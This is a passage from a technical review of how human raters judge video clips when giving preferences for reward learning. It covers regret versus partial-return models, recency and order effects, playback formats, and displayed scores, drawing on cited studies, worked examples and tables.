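It matters whether raters are forgetting or forecasting, because the usual remedy for forgetting is a shorter clip, which leaves more to guess. Raters who forecast will then pay even more attention to how the clip ends.

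### The regret model

Knox and colleagues built forecasting into the formula for preferences. Their regret model scores a clip by how much the agent's actions cost it, compared with the best it could have done. When every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

Here $R(\sigma)$ is the partial return. $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state, meaning the total reward an agent would collect from there onwards if it acted as well as possible. A clip in which every action is the best available has zero regret, and each worse action adds to it. The chance of preferring clip A is again a logistic function, but now the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

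$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(A) - \text{regret}(B)\big)}$$

For tasks that involve chance, the full version scores each action by its expected result. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move scores −1, except the one that reaches the destination, which scores 50, so the best possible total from there is 46. In clip A, the van drives three moves towards the destination. In clip B, it drives three moves away, but the first move crosses a coin that adds 1 and stays on the road.

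| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Value at the start | 46 | 46 |
| Value at the end | 49 | 44 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

A rater who judges clips by partial return prefers clip B 73 percent of the time because of the coin, while one who judges by regret prefers clip A 98 percent of the time. Most people would probably prefer clip A too.

### What people chose in the delivery task

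The example simplifies a task that Knox and colleagues gave to people recruited online. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid with coins, roadblocks and stretches of brick road that cost extra. Reaching the destination pays 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either ends the episode. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves on practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

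Of the 143 participants, 58 scored too low on questions about the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers. Few labelling projects can be this strict, so these answers are probably cleaner than usual.

The researchers paired every possible three-move clip with every other, giving nearly 30 million pairs. They sorted these by the difference in partial return and in how much the van's position improved from start to end. Then they sampled across the whole range, taking extra pairs for which the two models predict different winners. A second round added clips in which the episode ended, some before the third move. It was meant only to help the partial return model, which had done very badly on the first round.

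The main test compared pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 1, and separately pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 2. In both sets, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more. The rank correlation was about 0.3 and very unlikely to be due to chance. The values of the start and end states therefore affected people's choices independently of the rewards inside the clip.

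The regret model also predicted the answers better overall. Its average loss on answers held back from the fitting was 0.573, against 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for guessing. It therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 56 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return. This small improvement might be even smaller on randomly chosen clips, because the researchers had favoured pairs on which the models disagree.

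A more flexible model with a separate weight for each part of the formula had the lowest loss, 0.548. The table gives its weights, scaled so that the weight on partial return is 1.

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The end state counted almost as much as everything that happened in the clip. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because there is little to forget in three moves. The weight on the start state is even harder to explain that way, because people gave a clip less credit when the van had started in a good position, and someone who had forgotten the start would ignore it.

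But that weight is only about half of what the regret model requires. People seem to give an agent some credit for being in a good place even if it did nothing in the clip to get there.

### Why forecasts matter most for short clips

Short clips often show nothing that earns a reward. Knox and colleagues give chess, go and football as examples of tasks in which the reward stays the same until the end. Any two chess clips that stop before the game is over have the same partial return, even if one player is about to lose, so only the positions can distinguish them.

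A longer clip shows more of what a rater would otherwise have to forecast. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step while it is upright and nothing once it has fallen. A one-second clip that stops just as the robot tips over has the same sum as a one-second clip of steady walking, so a rater can tell which is better only by forecasting what happens next. If both clips run for four more seconds, the fallen robot spends 100 steps on the floor and its sum is lower. The two models agree completely on whole episodes that start in the same state, because no future reward remains after the episode ends. In simulations by Knox and colleagues with error-free answers, the regret model's advantage had disappeared by the time clips reached 20 steps.

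This creates a difficulty for the 1.5-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. They fitted sums of reward over each clip, but the clips generally began in different states, which they acknowledge makes the comparisons harder to interpret. They told people to judge only what the clip showed, which in the table of weights means setting the start and end values to zero, as the partial return model assumes.

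The instruction makes answers easier to interpret but discards information. In games with rare rewards, both clips fairly often scored zero, and the program that supplied labels then declared a tie. A person who followed the instruction strictly would also have to declare a tie, while a person who considered what would probably happen after the clips ended could often pick a winner.

The contractors don't seem to have followed the instruction strictly. In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Raters can see this progress in the clip, so rewarding it arguably obeys the instruction, but the progress only matters because overtaking may follow. Rewarding it also helped the agent trained on their answers, which did better than one that the researchers trained on the game's own score with a standard algorithm.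 The second agent rarely managed to pass a car by trial and error.

### What a program learns from forecasts

The Enduro result is surprising because the program treated the contractors' forecasts as if they were sums of rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake.

The regret of a clip is also a sum, of the regret at each step. If people answer by regret and the program fits a sum, it learns how far each action fell short of the best one. In the van example without the coin, each move towards the destination would get 0 and each move away −2. The highest possible total is 0, which the agent gets only by making the best choice every time, so an agent that maximises the total still learns the right behaviour. It may learn faster, because it gets a signal at every step instead of only on arrival.

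Memory errors do more damage, because they can raise the reward for bad behaviour such as stumbling.

Misreading raters' forecasts can still cause failures in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, and if the constant is large enough, the agent collects more reward by driving around forever than by arriving. Knox and colleagues had this problem with their human data. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, the agent scored −12.7 when they fitted sums of reward to the first round of answers and 0.999 when they fitted regret. Once the data included clips that ended early, which help determine the constant, both methods came close to the best possible score. The −12.7 is therefore mostly due to the constant and is poor evidence about how people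 judge clips.

### Clips from different stages of a task

Forecasting also affects which clips are worth comparing. To open a window, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm reaching for the handle and the other shows it pulling, the rater has to compare two different steps of the task, a problem Luan and colleagues call stage misalignment.

Researchers tested whether people favour later stages of a task by cutting one-second clips from recordings of a well-trained arm and asking which clip did more to achieve the task. People clearly preferred clips that started later. However, the test had only 20 answers per task, the researchers did the labelling themselves, and the question was almost a leading one.

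The result is still informative because it doesn't fit the regret model well. A well-trained arm makes nearly the best move at every step, so early and late clips should both have almost no regret, and under that model people should find them about equally good. The weights fitted to the delivery data predict the preference correctly, because a later clip has a higher value at both its start and its end, and people gave the end more weight. Partial return could also explain the preference if the later stages earn more reward per step. Forgetting can't explain it, since the clips lasted only a second.

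An answer that pulling is better than reaching tells the program little about how to reach. If a task has ten equally long stages, only about one random pair in ten comes from a single stage. The method that Luan and colleagues propose, STAIR, looks for such pairs without needing anyone to define the stages:

1. A neural network learns the temporal distance between states, which is small if the current agent easily gets from one to the other and large if it rarely does.
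2. The distance between two clips, $d$, is the average of four temporal distances: start to start, end to end, and each clip's start to the other's end.
3. Several reward functions predict which clip the rater will prefer, and $u$ measures how much they disagree.
4. The program shows the rater the pairs with the highest score,

$$I = (2 - d)(0.1 + u),$$

with $d$ and $u$ both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with no distance between its clips scores twice as high as the most distant pair with the same disagreement. The network keeps learning as the agent improves, because an agent that has learned to grasp the handle gets from reaching to pulling more easily than before.

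The researchers compared STAIR with PEBBLE, the earlier method by Lee and colleagues, on a task in which the arm opens a door. These are the average success rates over five runs:

| Answers | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

The answers came from a scripted teacher that adds up rewards, so comparing reaching with pulling is no harder for it than comparing two clips of reaching. The improvement must therefore come from more useful pairs, not from easier judgements. Human raters might benefit more, because the judgements should also get easier for them. In a blind check with 50 pairs per task, the researchers judged that STAIR's pairs came from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's.

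Pairing similar clips also makes raters' forecasts less of a problem for a program that fits sums of reward. If two clips share a start state and an end state, the state values cancel, and the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. STAIR's pairs meet this condition only roughly, but they should come much closer to it than random pairs.

### An experiment to separate forecasting from forgetting

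The same cancellation allows a test for forgetting alone. Suppose a van drives along a straight road and pays one large toll. In one clip the toll is near the start, and in the other it is just before the end. Both clips have the same start, end and total cost, so they have the same partial return and regret. A rater with a perfect memory has no reason to prefer either, whether or not they think about the future, but a rater with recency bias will prefer the clip with the early toll.

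A toll is better for this purpose than a stumble because every van has to pay it. A robot that stumbles just before the clip ends may be about to stumble again, while one that stumbled early has had time to show that it recovered. People might therefore reasonably prefer the early stumble, even if they remember both perfectly.

The experimenters could test for forecasting by using the same footage in two clips and changing only the map, so that the destination lies ahead of the van in one and behind it in the other. The rewards and their order are identical, so memory for them can't affect the choice. As a check, the experimenters would tell some raters beforehand that the van goes out of service when the clip ends and that nothing afterwards counts.

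| Comparison | If raters only forecast | If raters only forget |
|---|---|---|
| Early toll or late toll | No preference | Prefer the early toll |
| Destination ahead or behind | Prefer ahead | No preference |
| Destination ahead or behind, van then out of service | No preference | No preference |

People may well do both, and the design can measure each effect separately. About 200 answers per comparison would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60–40 preference, though somewhat more answers would be needed if each person answers several times. Repeating the toll comparison with clips of 3, 10 and 30 seconds would also show how quickly the memory error grows with clip length.

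Forecasting probably dominates in clips of a few seconds, and forgetting probably begins to show somewhere above ten seconds. People forecast in three-move clips, where memory hardly matters. Viewers in the video-quality tests marked down late faults more than early ones in 30-second sequences, although they had little reason to forecast anything about a test sequence.

### Whether raters have to know the best behaviour

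The regret model compares an agent with the best possible behaviour, which raters may not know. *SP3O* raises this objection, and Knox and colleagues concede that their assumption will be less accurate where raters have less expertise. Few people, for example, know the best way for a four-legged robot to recover from a slip.

Raters may only need to tell better from worse. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery task so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most positions. The regret model still predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

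A model of raters can also have them forecast what happens after the clip without assuming that the agent will act perfectly. In *SP3O*, the rater assumes that the agent will carry on as it has been doing. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose a more general version, in which raters judge each action by what they believe the agent can do. For example, taking a short road along a cliff is a good choice for a car that drives perfectly but a terrible one for a car that sometimes swerves.

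They tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. Everyone then compared pairs from the same set of clips, each pair showing a faster and a more cautious drive along the same route. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen safe driving ($p = 0.015$).

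All three groups judged clips from the same set, so differences in the clips or in how well people remembered them are unlikely to explain the result. But the effect was small, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they believe about this car.

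If raters' beliefs do affect their answers, wrong beliefs can make the agent worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent made some of its moves at random. When half of the moves were random, agents scored −7.4 if the simulated rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control. The agents trained with the mistaken rater learned to walk too close to the edge. Underestimating the agent's control also lowered scores. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 if the rater knew this and 3.5 if the rater thought half of its moves were random. But when 10 percent of the moves were random, agents did better if the rater wrongly assumed perfect control.

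Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative selection of recordings of the current agent before they answer, since a flattering selection could steer their answers. The contractors in 2017 prepared by playing the Atari games. That would have taught them to recognise a good move, but not how likely the agent was to follow it with another.

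## Side-by-side, sequential, looped and user-controlled playback

A designer who can't shorten the clips can still change how they play, so that raters have less to remember or can rewatch what they missed. Researchers have mostly relied on argument to choose between playback formats, because hardly anyone has tested them against each other.

### What each mode asks of the rater

When two clips play side by side, the rater doesn't have to remember one while watching the other, but can look directly at only one at a time, which Pinson and Wolf name as the drawback of side-by-side video tests. Suppose a rater switches between the clips every second, and one robot stumbles for half a second. The rater has a 25 percent chance of looking at the other clip for the whole stumble. If the clips loop and the rater's glances are independently timed on each play, the chance of missing the stumble every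 time drops to about 6 percent after two plays and 2 percent after three. People also notice some movement out of the corner of the eye, so the real figures are probably lower, but a single side-by-side showing is still risky when short events matter.

When the clips play in turn, the rater can give each one full attention but has to remember the first while watching the second. If memory fades with a time constant of 20 seconds, as assumed earlier, each moment of the first clip has 93 percent of the weight of the matching moment in the second for 1.5-second clips, 61 percent for ten-second clips and 22 percent for thirty-second clips. The order should therefore have little effect for very short clips and a large effect for long ones. If both robots mostly stumble, fading may favour the first clip, because its bad moments have less weight by the time the rater answers.

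Looping gives the rater more chances to see the early moments. Two loops of a side-by-side pair take as long as playing both clips once in turn, and a rater can watch the left clip during the first loop and the right one during the second. A rater who does this has to remember the first clip, just as in sequential playback.

Raters who can pause, replay and scrub can go straight to the moment they are unsure about. But they have to realise they missed something, and some may replay the most striking moment instead, which would give it even more weight.

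Williams, Evdokimov and colleagues (2025) compared some of these modes directly in *Detection of artifacts in clean and corrupted video pairs*, a small experiment in which five people marked visual faults in pairs of videos. The videos played side by side, one at a time with a button to switch between them, or in a split screen with a movable dividing line. People found about 25 percent of the corrupted pixels with every interface, and the time they took didn't differ significantly between interfaces for four of the five. Side-by-side viewing made them look over more of the screen. The kind of fault affected detection but the interface apparently did not, although five people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

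This result is also hard to apply to robots. The two videos in such a test show the same scene, so a viewer can compare them frame by frame. Two clips of an agent usually show different moments, so switching between them wouldn't make a difference in gait stand out. Playing the clips in sync helps most when both start from a similar state, because the rater can then see which robot gets ahead.

### Bewley and Lecue's argument for endless loops

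Bewley and Lecue asked people to compare whole episodes of 200 or 300 steps from four simple tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. They placed the videos side by side because playing them in turn could affect the judgement, for instance by making the first video the standard for the second. They also cite the peak-end rule as a reason to expect raters to favour later and more intense moments. They hoped to partly reduce this effect by looping the videos endlessly and setting no time limit, so that people could review every part many times.

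This is a reason for choosing the design, but the survey can't show whether looping helped because all 62 people saw the same format. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) also gives a reason for its design rather than a measured effect. Viewers had unlimited time to compare videos on two displays, which was meant to make their answers more accurate.

Raters may not watch for long even when they have no time limit. Bewley and Lecue planned for about ten answers a minute, or six seconds per pair. A 200-step episode lasts eight seconds at 25 steps a second and four seconds at 50, so a rater working at that pace would see it one and a half times at most.

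There is also a theoretical problem with the argument. Suppose that memory fades exponentially, that every viewing counts, and that the rater answers at the end of the $n$th loop. The weight of a moment $t$ seconds into a clip of $d$ seconds is then

$$w(t) = e^{-(d-t)/\tau}\,\big(1 + e^{-d/\tau} + \dots + e^{-(n-1)d/\tau}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant. The term in brackets is the same for every moment, so extra loops leave the balance between early and late moments exactly as it was. With $\tau = 20$ seconds, the first half of a ten-second clip keeps its 44 percent of the weight however often the clip loops.

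Looping can help for two other reasons. Raters can use a second viewing to look for things they missed, which the formula leaves out. They can also answer partway through a loop. If they answer halfway through, after many loops, they saw the first half of the clip most recently, and it has 56 percent of the weight. If they answer at a random moment, the ending has no advantage on average. Neither reason applies to the peak, which is just as striking in every loop.

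Looping doesn't solve the credit problem either. On two of the four tasks, agents trained on the survey answers did almost as well as agents trained on a program's answers, but on the other two they failed to learn the intended behaviour. One of these was a maze with food near the top, where the fitted reward function rewarded the whole upper third. Most recorded runs that reached that area had gone on to the food, so even raters with perfect memory would have given answers consistent with this mistake.

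### Order effects in text and speech

The best evidence on sequential presentation in preference learning comes from chatbot answers. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts with two answers each and presented the answers as text to 48 people and as computer-generated speech to 46 others. Both groups got the two answers one after the other, in varied order. They rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't show the number, then chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each recording through once without skipping, and could then replay it as often as they liked.

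People rated the second answer an estimated 2.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), and the effect didn't differ significantly between text and speech. It is small compared with the average gap between the two answers when people named a winner, which was 28 points for speech and 42 for text. It could still decide close cases, since people who declared a tie had rated the answers less than 4 points apart on average.

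The recency effect appeared even though readers could reread and listeners could replay. In 214 of the 920 audio trials (23.3 percent), listeners went back to the first recording after hearing the second. We can't tell whether going back corrected the bias, because the listeners who did so may have been those who were already unsure.

These results don't transfer easily to silent video. An audio trial took more than two minutes on average, while a pair of robot clips can take a few seconds, so viewers have much less time to forget the first clip. But a listener can sum up the first answer in a few words, which is harder to do with a robot's gait. The study also had no side-by-side condition, so it can't show how much of the order effect that format would remove.

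The first option can also have the advantage, as in *First Is Best*. In an experiment by Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, people tasted two to five wines in turn and then chose the best. The first wine had a large advantage, although people who knew a lot about wine also favoured the last ones in longer sequences. So a designer can't correct for order by assuming that the second clip has an advantage and subtracting a fixed amount.

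*Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* suggests that memory is involved in order effects. People chose their favourites from a series of artworks. A distracting task between the pictures seemed to weaken the advantage of the early ones, and a distracting delay after the last picture that of the late ones. A labelling project could add such a delay before the vote, but this would slow labelling and probably make raters forget more of both clips.

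Broukhim and colleagues recommend varying the order and collecting continuous ratings instead of simple choices, because an analyst can later correct a rating for the average order effect but can't correct a single choice. With many choices, however, a program can estimate the order effect if the database records which clip came first. Vestergaard and Schultz estimated the effect this way from choices between streams of coins.

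Continuous ratings show how strong a preference is, but people use rating scales very differently. In a 2026 study of generated videos, which the next part describes, one annotator called the winner "much better" in 5 percent of comparisons and another did so in 63 percent.

### Rating several videos on one page

Raters who score each clip separately can compare more than two at a time. *HEMVIP* (Jonell, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) puts up to eight ten-second videos of a talking character on one page, each with a slider from 0 to 100. Only one video plays at a time, and the rater chooses which, so the viewing is sequential but the ratings are made in parallel. Each slider matches the colour of the border around its video, which should make raters less likely to score the wrong clip, a mistake that Pinson and Wolf found fairly common.

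The researchers repeated an earlier study in which people had compared the same videos in pairs. Seven comparisons between versions of the animation software, each with four questions, gave 28 results. When the analysis counted only which video got the higher score, the two methods agreed on whether the difference was statistically significant in 23 results and favoured the same version in the other five. When it also used the size of the rating differences, all but one of the results matched.

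Rating a page of eight videos took 176 seconds on average, while comparing a single pair in a similar study took about 32 seconds. At that rate, comparing all 28 possible pairs of eight videos would take about 900 seconds, about five times as long. The benefit for reward learning is smaller than this difference suggests, because the 28 comparisons derived from ratings all come from eight scores. One careless score affects seven comparisons, but the usual loss function treats each comparison as separate evidence.

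The methods' agreement is also weak evidence about how memory affected the ratings. Each method's results average about 14,000 ratings, and the methods would still agree if raters favoured good endings in both studies. Playing all eight videos once takes 80 seconds, so by the end, more than a minute has passed since the first. The average rater had time to watch each video about twice. Most participants complained of repetition, which suggests that fewer than eight would be better.

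### How recent video studies control playback

Researchers who compare generated or restored videos mostly use a similar design. In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) collected 2,696 comparisons between clips from six video generators. The software chooses at random which clip goes on the left. It locks the voting buttons until ten seconds after both clips have loaded and started together, which is long enough for each to play in full at least once. Annotators can pause or restart both clips with a single key.

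Clips that start together can fall out of sync if their lengths differ. One generator's clips lasted about eight seconds and the others' about five. If each clip loops separately, the shorter one restarts while the longer one is still playing, and it has played twice by the time voting opens. The same would happen with clips of agents if some episodes end early.

One annotator, who was also one of the researchers, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7 percent of the time. Random slips in about 5 percent of answers on each pass would produce that figure. Different annotators agreed only 66.9 percent of the time, so most of the disagreement between annotators probably comes from differences in taste or standards. The retest can't detect a preference for clips that end well, because an annotator with that preference would make the same choice both times.

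*AbsoluteDegradation* (Jastrzębski, Glinkowski and colleagues, 2026) prevents clips from drifting out of sync by playing them all in a single looping player. The player shows the damaged old film at the top and two restored versions below, with their sides assigned at random. The voting buttons unlock after one full seven-second loop, and raters can't declare a tie. Raters recruited through a paid online platform took a median of six and a half minutes for 15 clips, or 26 seconds per clip, which is enough for fewer than four loops even if they spent none of it reading the instructions.

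If the buttons unlock at the end of a loop, a rater who votes immediately has just seen how both clips end, which is when recency bias should be strongest. Unlocking them at a random point in the second loop instead would take almost no extra work.

*GScomp-QA* (2026) allows up to three loops and accepts scores after the first. Older tests often repeated the whole pair. In one standard method that Pinson and Wolf describe, viewers see each pair twice before they rate it. In *FVV Live* (2020), viewers saw every side-by-side pair twice, with left and right swapped the second time, and voted each time. *Perceptual quality comparison between single-layer and scalable videos* (2012) showed the clips in each pair one after the other, with a grey screen between them, and let people replay each pair as often as they wanted.

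The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that publishes standards for video quality tests, allows several of these formats. ITU (2008) has an annex on showing two sequences at the same time, including how to synchronise them. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) lists side-by-side, split-screen and repeated playback among the acceptable changes to its methods.

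### What random order removes and what it leaves

Playing clips in random order, or placing them on random sides, doesn't make any single answer more accurate. It stops a bias towards one position from consistently favouring one kind of behaviour. To see how far this goes, we can add an order effect $b$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(S(B) - S(A) - bz\big)}$$

Here $S$ is the rater's score for a clip, and $z$ is 1 if clip A plays second and −1 if it plays first, so a positive $b$ means the rater favours the second clip.

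The two walking robots from the first worked example are a useful test. The steady walker (clip A) has the higher partial return, 2.0 against 1.0, but the stumbler (clip B) has the higher peak-end score, 0.8 against 0.45. With $b = 0.5$, raters choose A this often:

| How the rater scores clips | A plays first | A plays second | Average over both orders | No order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 62% | 82% | 72% | 73% |
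| Peak-end rule | 30% | 54% | 42% | 41% |

Playing the clips in random order almost completely removes the bias for the rater who adds up rewards. The peak-end rater still prefers the stumbling robot on average, because its good stride comes at the end of its clip whichever clip plays first.

A program can also estimate $b$ along with the reward function, which corrects each answer instead of relying on the average. This works best when the order is random. If the newer agent's clip always played second, the program couldn't separate a preference for the newer agent from a preference for the second position.

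Side-by-side playback needs random placement too, since raters may habitually look at the left clip first or prefer one side when they can't decide. Showing each pair twice with the sides swapped is a stricter check, because a rater who picks the left clip both times is either favouring that side or guessing. But it doubles the number of comparisons, and for most projects comparing a new pair would probably improve the reward function more.

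If a robot falls in the last half-second of a clip, changing the clip's side of the screen or its place in the playback order does not make the fall appear any earlier in the clip. The designer could let the recording run for a few seconds after the fall, but that would make the clip longer.

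## Summaries, computed scores and group views

Even with looping and replay, the rater must watch, remember and weigh every moment of a clip. A designer can reduce this work by replacing the plain recording with, for example, a drawing of the robot's path, a plot of its speed, a few selected moments, a computed score, or many clips shown at once. The rater then has less to remember, but the designer has already chosen which aspects of the behaviour matter.

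| Display | What it preserves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Path drawn as a still picture | The whole route, with early and late parts equally visible | Speed, pauses, posture and repeat visits to the same spot |
| Plot of a measurement over time | When things happened and how long they lasted | Everything the designer didn't measure |
| Selected moments | Decisions with a lot at stake | Ordinary behaviour and how much of it there was |
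| Computed score | The exact total, however long the clip | Anything the score leaves out |
| Groups of clips | The range of things the agent does | Details of any one clip |

A drawn path works well when the rater mainly needs to judge position, as with a delivery van, but badly when the rater has to judge how a robot walks. A plot makes duration easy to see, because five seconds of stumbling take up five times the width of one second.

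Even when people can see a whole record, they don't necessarily add it up. The people in Varey and Kahneman's experiment saw a stranger's discomfort ratings and still judged mostly by the peak and the end. The highest point and the right-hand end of a plot may attract attention in the same way. A computed score avoids this problem because a program adds up the whole record.

### Three ways to steer raters towards a rule

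*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports the most thorough tests of computed scores. The researchers chose a formula first and tried to get people to answer in line with it, whereas most research on preference models looks for a formula that fits people's answers. They used the delivery task and tested two formulas, partial return and regret (how much worse the van's moves were than the best possible route). All participants first learned what each coin, road surface and collision was worth.

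In the first experiment, the researchers showed two groups computed numbers next to each clip. One group saw the clip's score and its components. The other saw the best possible total from the start, the best total still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between them, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group saw only the clips. All three groups had seen these numbers while practising, so they differed only in what was on the screen when they answered. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers.

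In the second experiment, they trained people to follow a rule without showing any numbers during the real task. For partial return, the training went as follows:

1. Participants learned how to compute the "score so far" and worked it out for three clips, with feedback.
2. They compared six pairs in whatever way they liked.
3. The researchers told them to choose by the score so far and took them through an example.
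4. They compared six more pairs, with feedback on each answer.
5. The researchers told them how not to choose, for instance by picking the van that looked likely to score more later, and gave them a last six pairs with feedback.

The control group learned what the score so far was, but did not learn to base choices on it. A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new task, in which a spaceship crosses asteroid fields to reach Earth.

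In the third experiment, only the question changed. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the regret group which path reflected "better decision-making". A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. When chance is involved, regret depends on the decision, while a third rule, change in expected return, also depends on how the decision happened to turn out. To steer people towards this third rule, the researchers asked them which path they would prefer to start with.

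The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target rule ranks higher. The last column compares how often reward functions fitted to the two groups' answers led to near-optimal driving.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (intervention, control) | Control group | After intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
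| Number on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
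| Question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the number had a large effect. The control group's 48.6 percent was no better than guessing, probably in part because the researchers deliberately included pairs on which the two rules disagree. About a quarter of the answers still didn't match the displayed number, though some of those pairs may have had equal scores.

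Agreement rose to about the same level in the trained groups. But these groups were also asked a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", from the one the control group answered, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the wording. Judging by what the researchers paid, training took about 15 minutes per person. That adds 18 seconds per answer for someone who gives 50 answers, but less than a second for someone who gives 1,000.

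In the spaceship task, training still worked for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to compute. On a seven-point scale, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. People trained on regret also had less room to improve, since the untrained control group already agreed with the regret rule 73 percent of the time.

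Changing the question takes no extra work, but it clearly worked only for partial return. When chance was involved, neither new question had a significant effect on agreement with its target rule. The question meant to target change in expected return instead moved people's choices significantly closer to the regret rule, so a designer can't assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

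All but the first of these experiments are small. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the rewards or preferred hitting a sheep: 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. Their statistical tests treated every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

The one clear failure in the last column came mostly from the choice of clips rather than from the raters. The van rarely reaches the destination in clips of random driving, and without examples of arrival, a program that fits partial returns can't determine whether arriving is better than driving around forever. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van arrives early, the learned reward functions improved for every group. Raters can follow the intended rule closely and still produce poor training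 data if the clips are badly chosen.

### Whether a displayed score dictates the answer

These people are arguably no longer giving preferences. The question "Which path has the highest score so far?" has a correct answer, which a program that knows the rewards can compute without any raters. The researchers accept this objection to the displayed numbers, which they present as a proof of concept because a real project doesn't know the true reward function. They regard training and rewording as the practical methods.

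They also say that the interventions change only how a person turns their underlying reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself. As evidence, they note that each group's answers fitted its own target rule best. If the interventions had simply taught people more about the rewards, the better-informed group should have fitted both rules better.

This is a good reply to the narrower worry that people were just learning the rewards. But it can't show that a display doesn't change people's own values, because the researchers gave participants the values to use. Someone judging a robot's gait has no such list of values, and a number on the screen might well change their idea of good walking.

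Participants trained on partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. The partial return group still followed its rule about three quarters of the time. People can evidently apply a rule without adopting it, which fits the researchers' claim, but it also means that choices that mostly match a rule are no evidence that people endorse it.

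In a real project, the displayed number would have to come from the current learned reward function, which may be wrong. Suppose that the number makes up a share $w$ of the rater's judgement and the rater's own view makes up the rest. If the program then fits the new answers perfectly, the error in the reward function shrinks only by the factor $w$ in each round:

$$e_{k+1} = w\,e_k$$

After five rounds, about 3 percent of the original error is left with $w = 0.5$, and 59 percent is left with $w = 0.9$. Without the display, one round would be enough to remove the error. Real correction would be slower in every case, because programs usually keep the old answers too.

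A displayed score also corrects a memory error only if the rater gives it a lot of weight. In the earlier example of two walking robots, a strict peak-end rater scores the steady walker at 0.45 and the stumbler at 0.8, although the steady walker averages 0.5 reward per step and the stumbler 0.25. If the rater combines their own impression with the displayed average, they choose the steady walker only when the average gets more than 58 percent of the weight.

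Training people to use a rule could be more useful against forgetting. For instance, a project could teach raters to count the seconds a robot spends stumbling, which requires no knowledge of the reward function. The delivery experiments can't show whether this would work, because their clips were only three moves long and people had very little to remember.

### The score as a tiebreaker

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, showed people each clip's total reward to use only when they couldn't decide. Their method starts with a rough reward function, such as one that rewards a robot arm for moving its hand towards an object, and uses people's comparisons to learn a correction to it. They tested it with five volunteers, who answered 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window. The clips played side by side with the totals above them, and the volunteers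 were told to avoid ties.

Cao and colleagues illustrate a kind of comparison in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, even though they could see the totals, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. The researchers don't say how often this happened, and everyone who labelled the clips saw the totals, so the study can't show how much the display affected the answers overall.

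This conflicts less with the delivery experiments than it seems to, because the delivery participants had learned that the score was the goal, and the researchers had excluded those who didn't understand it. The volunteers watching the robot arm had their own ideas of what a good movement looks like, and their instructions left them free to apply those ideas.

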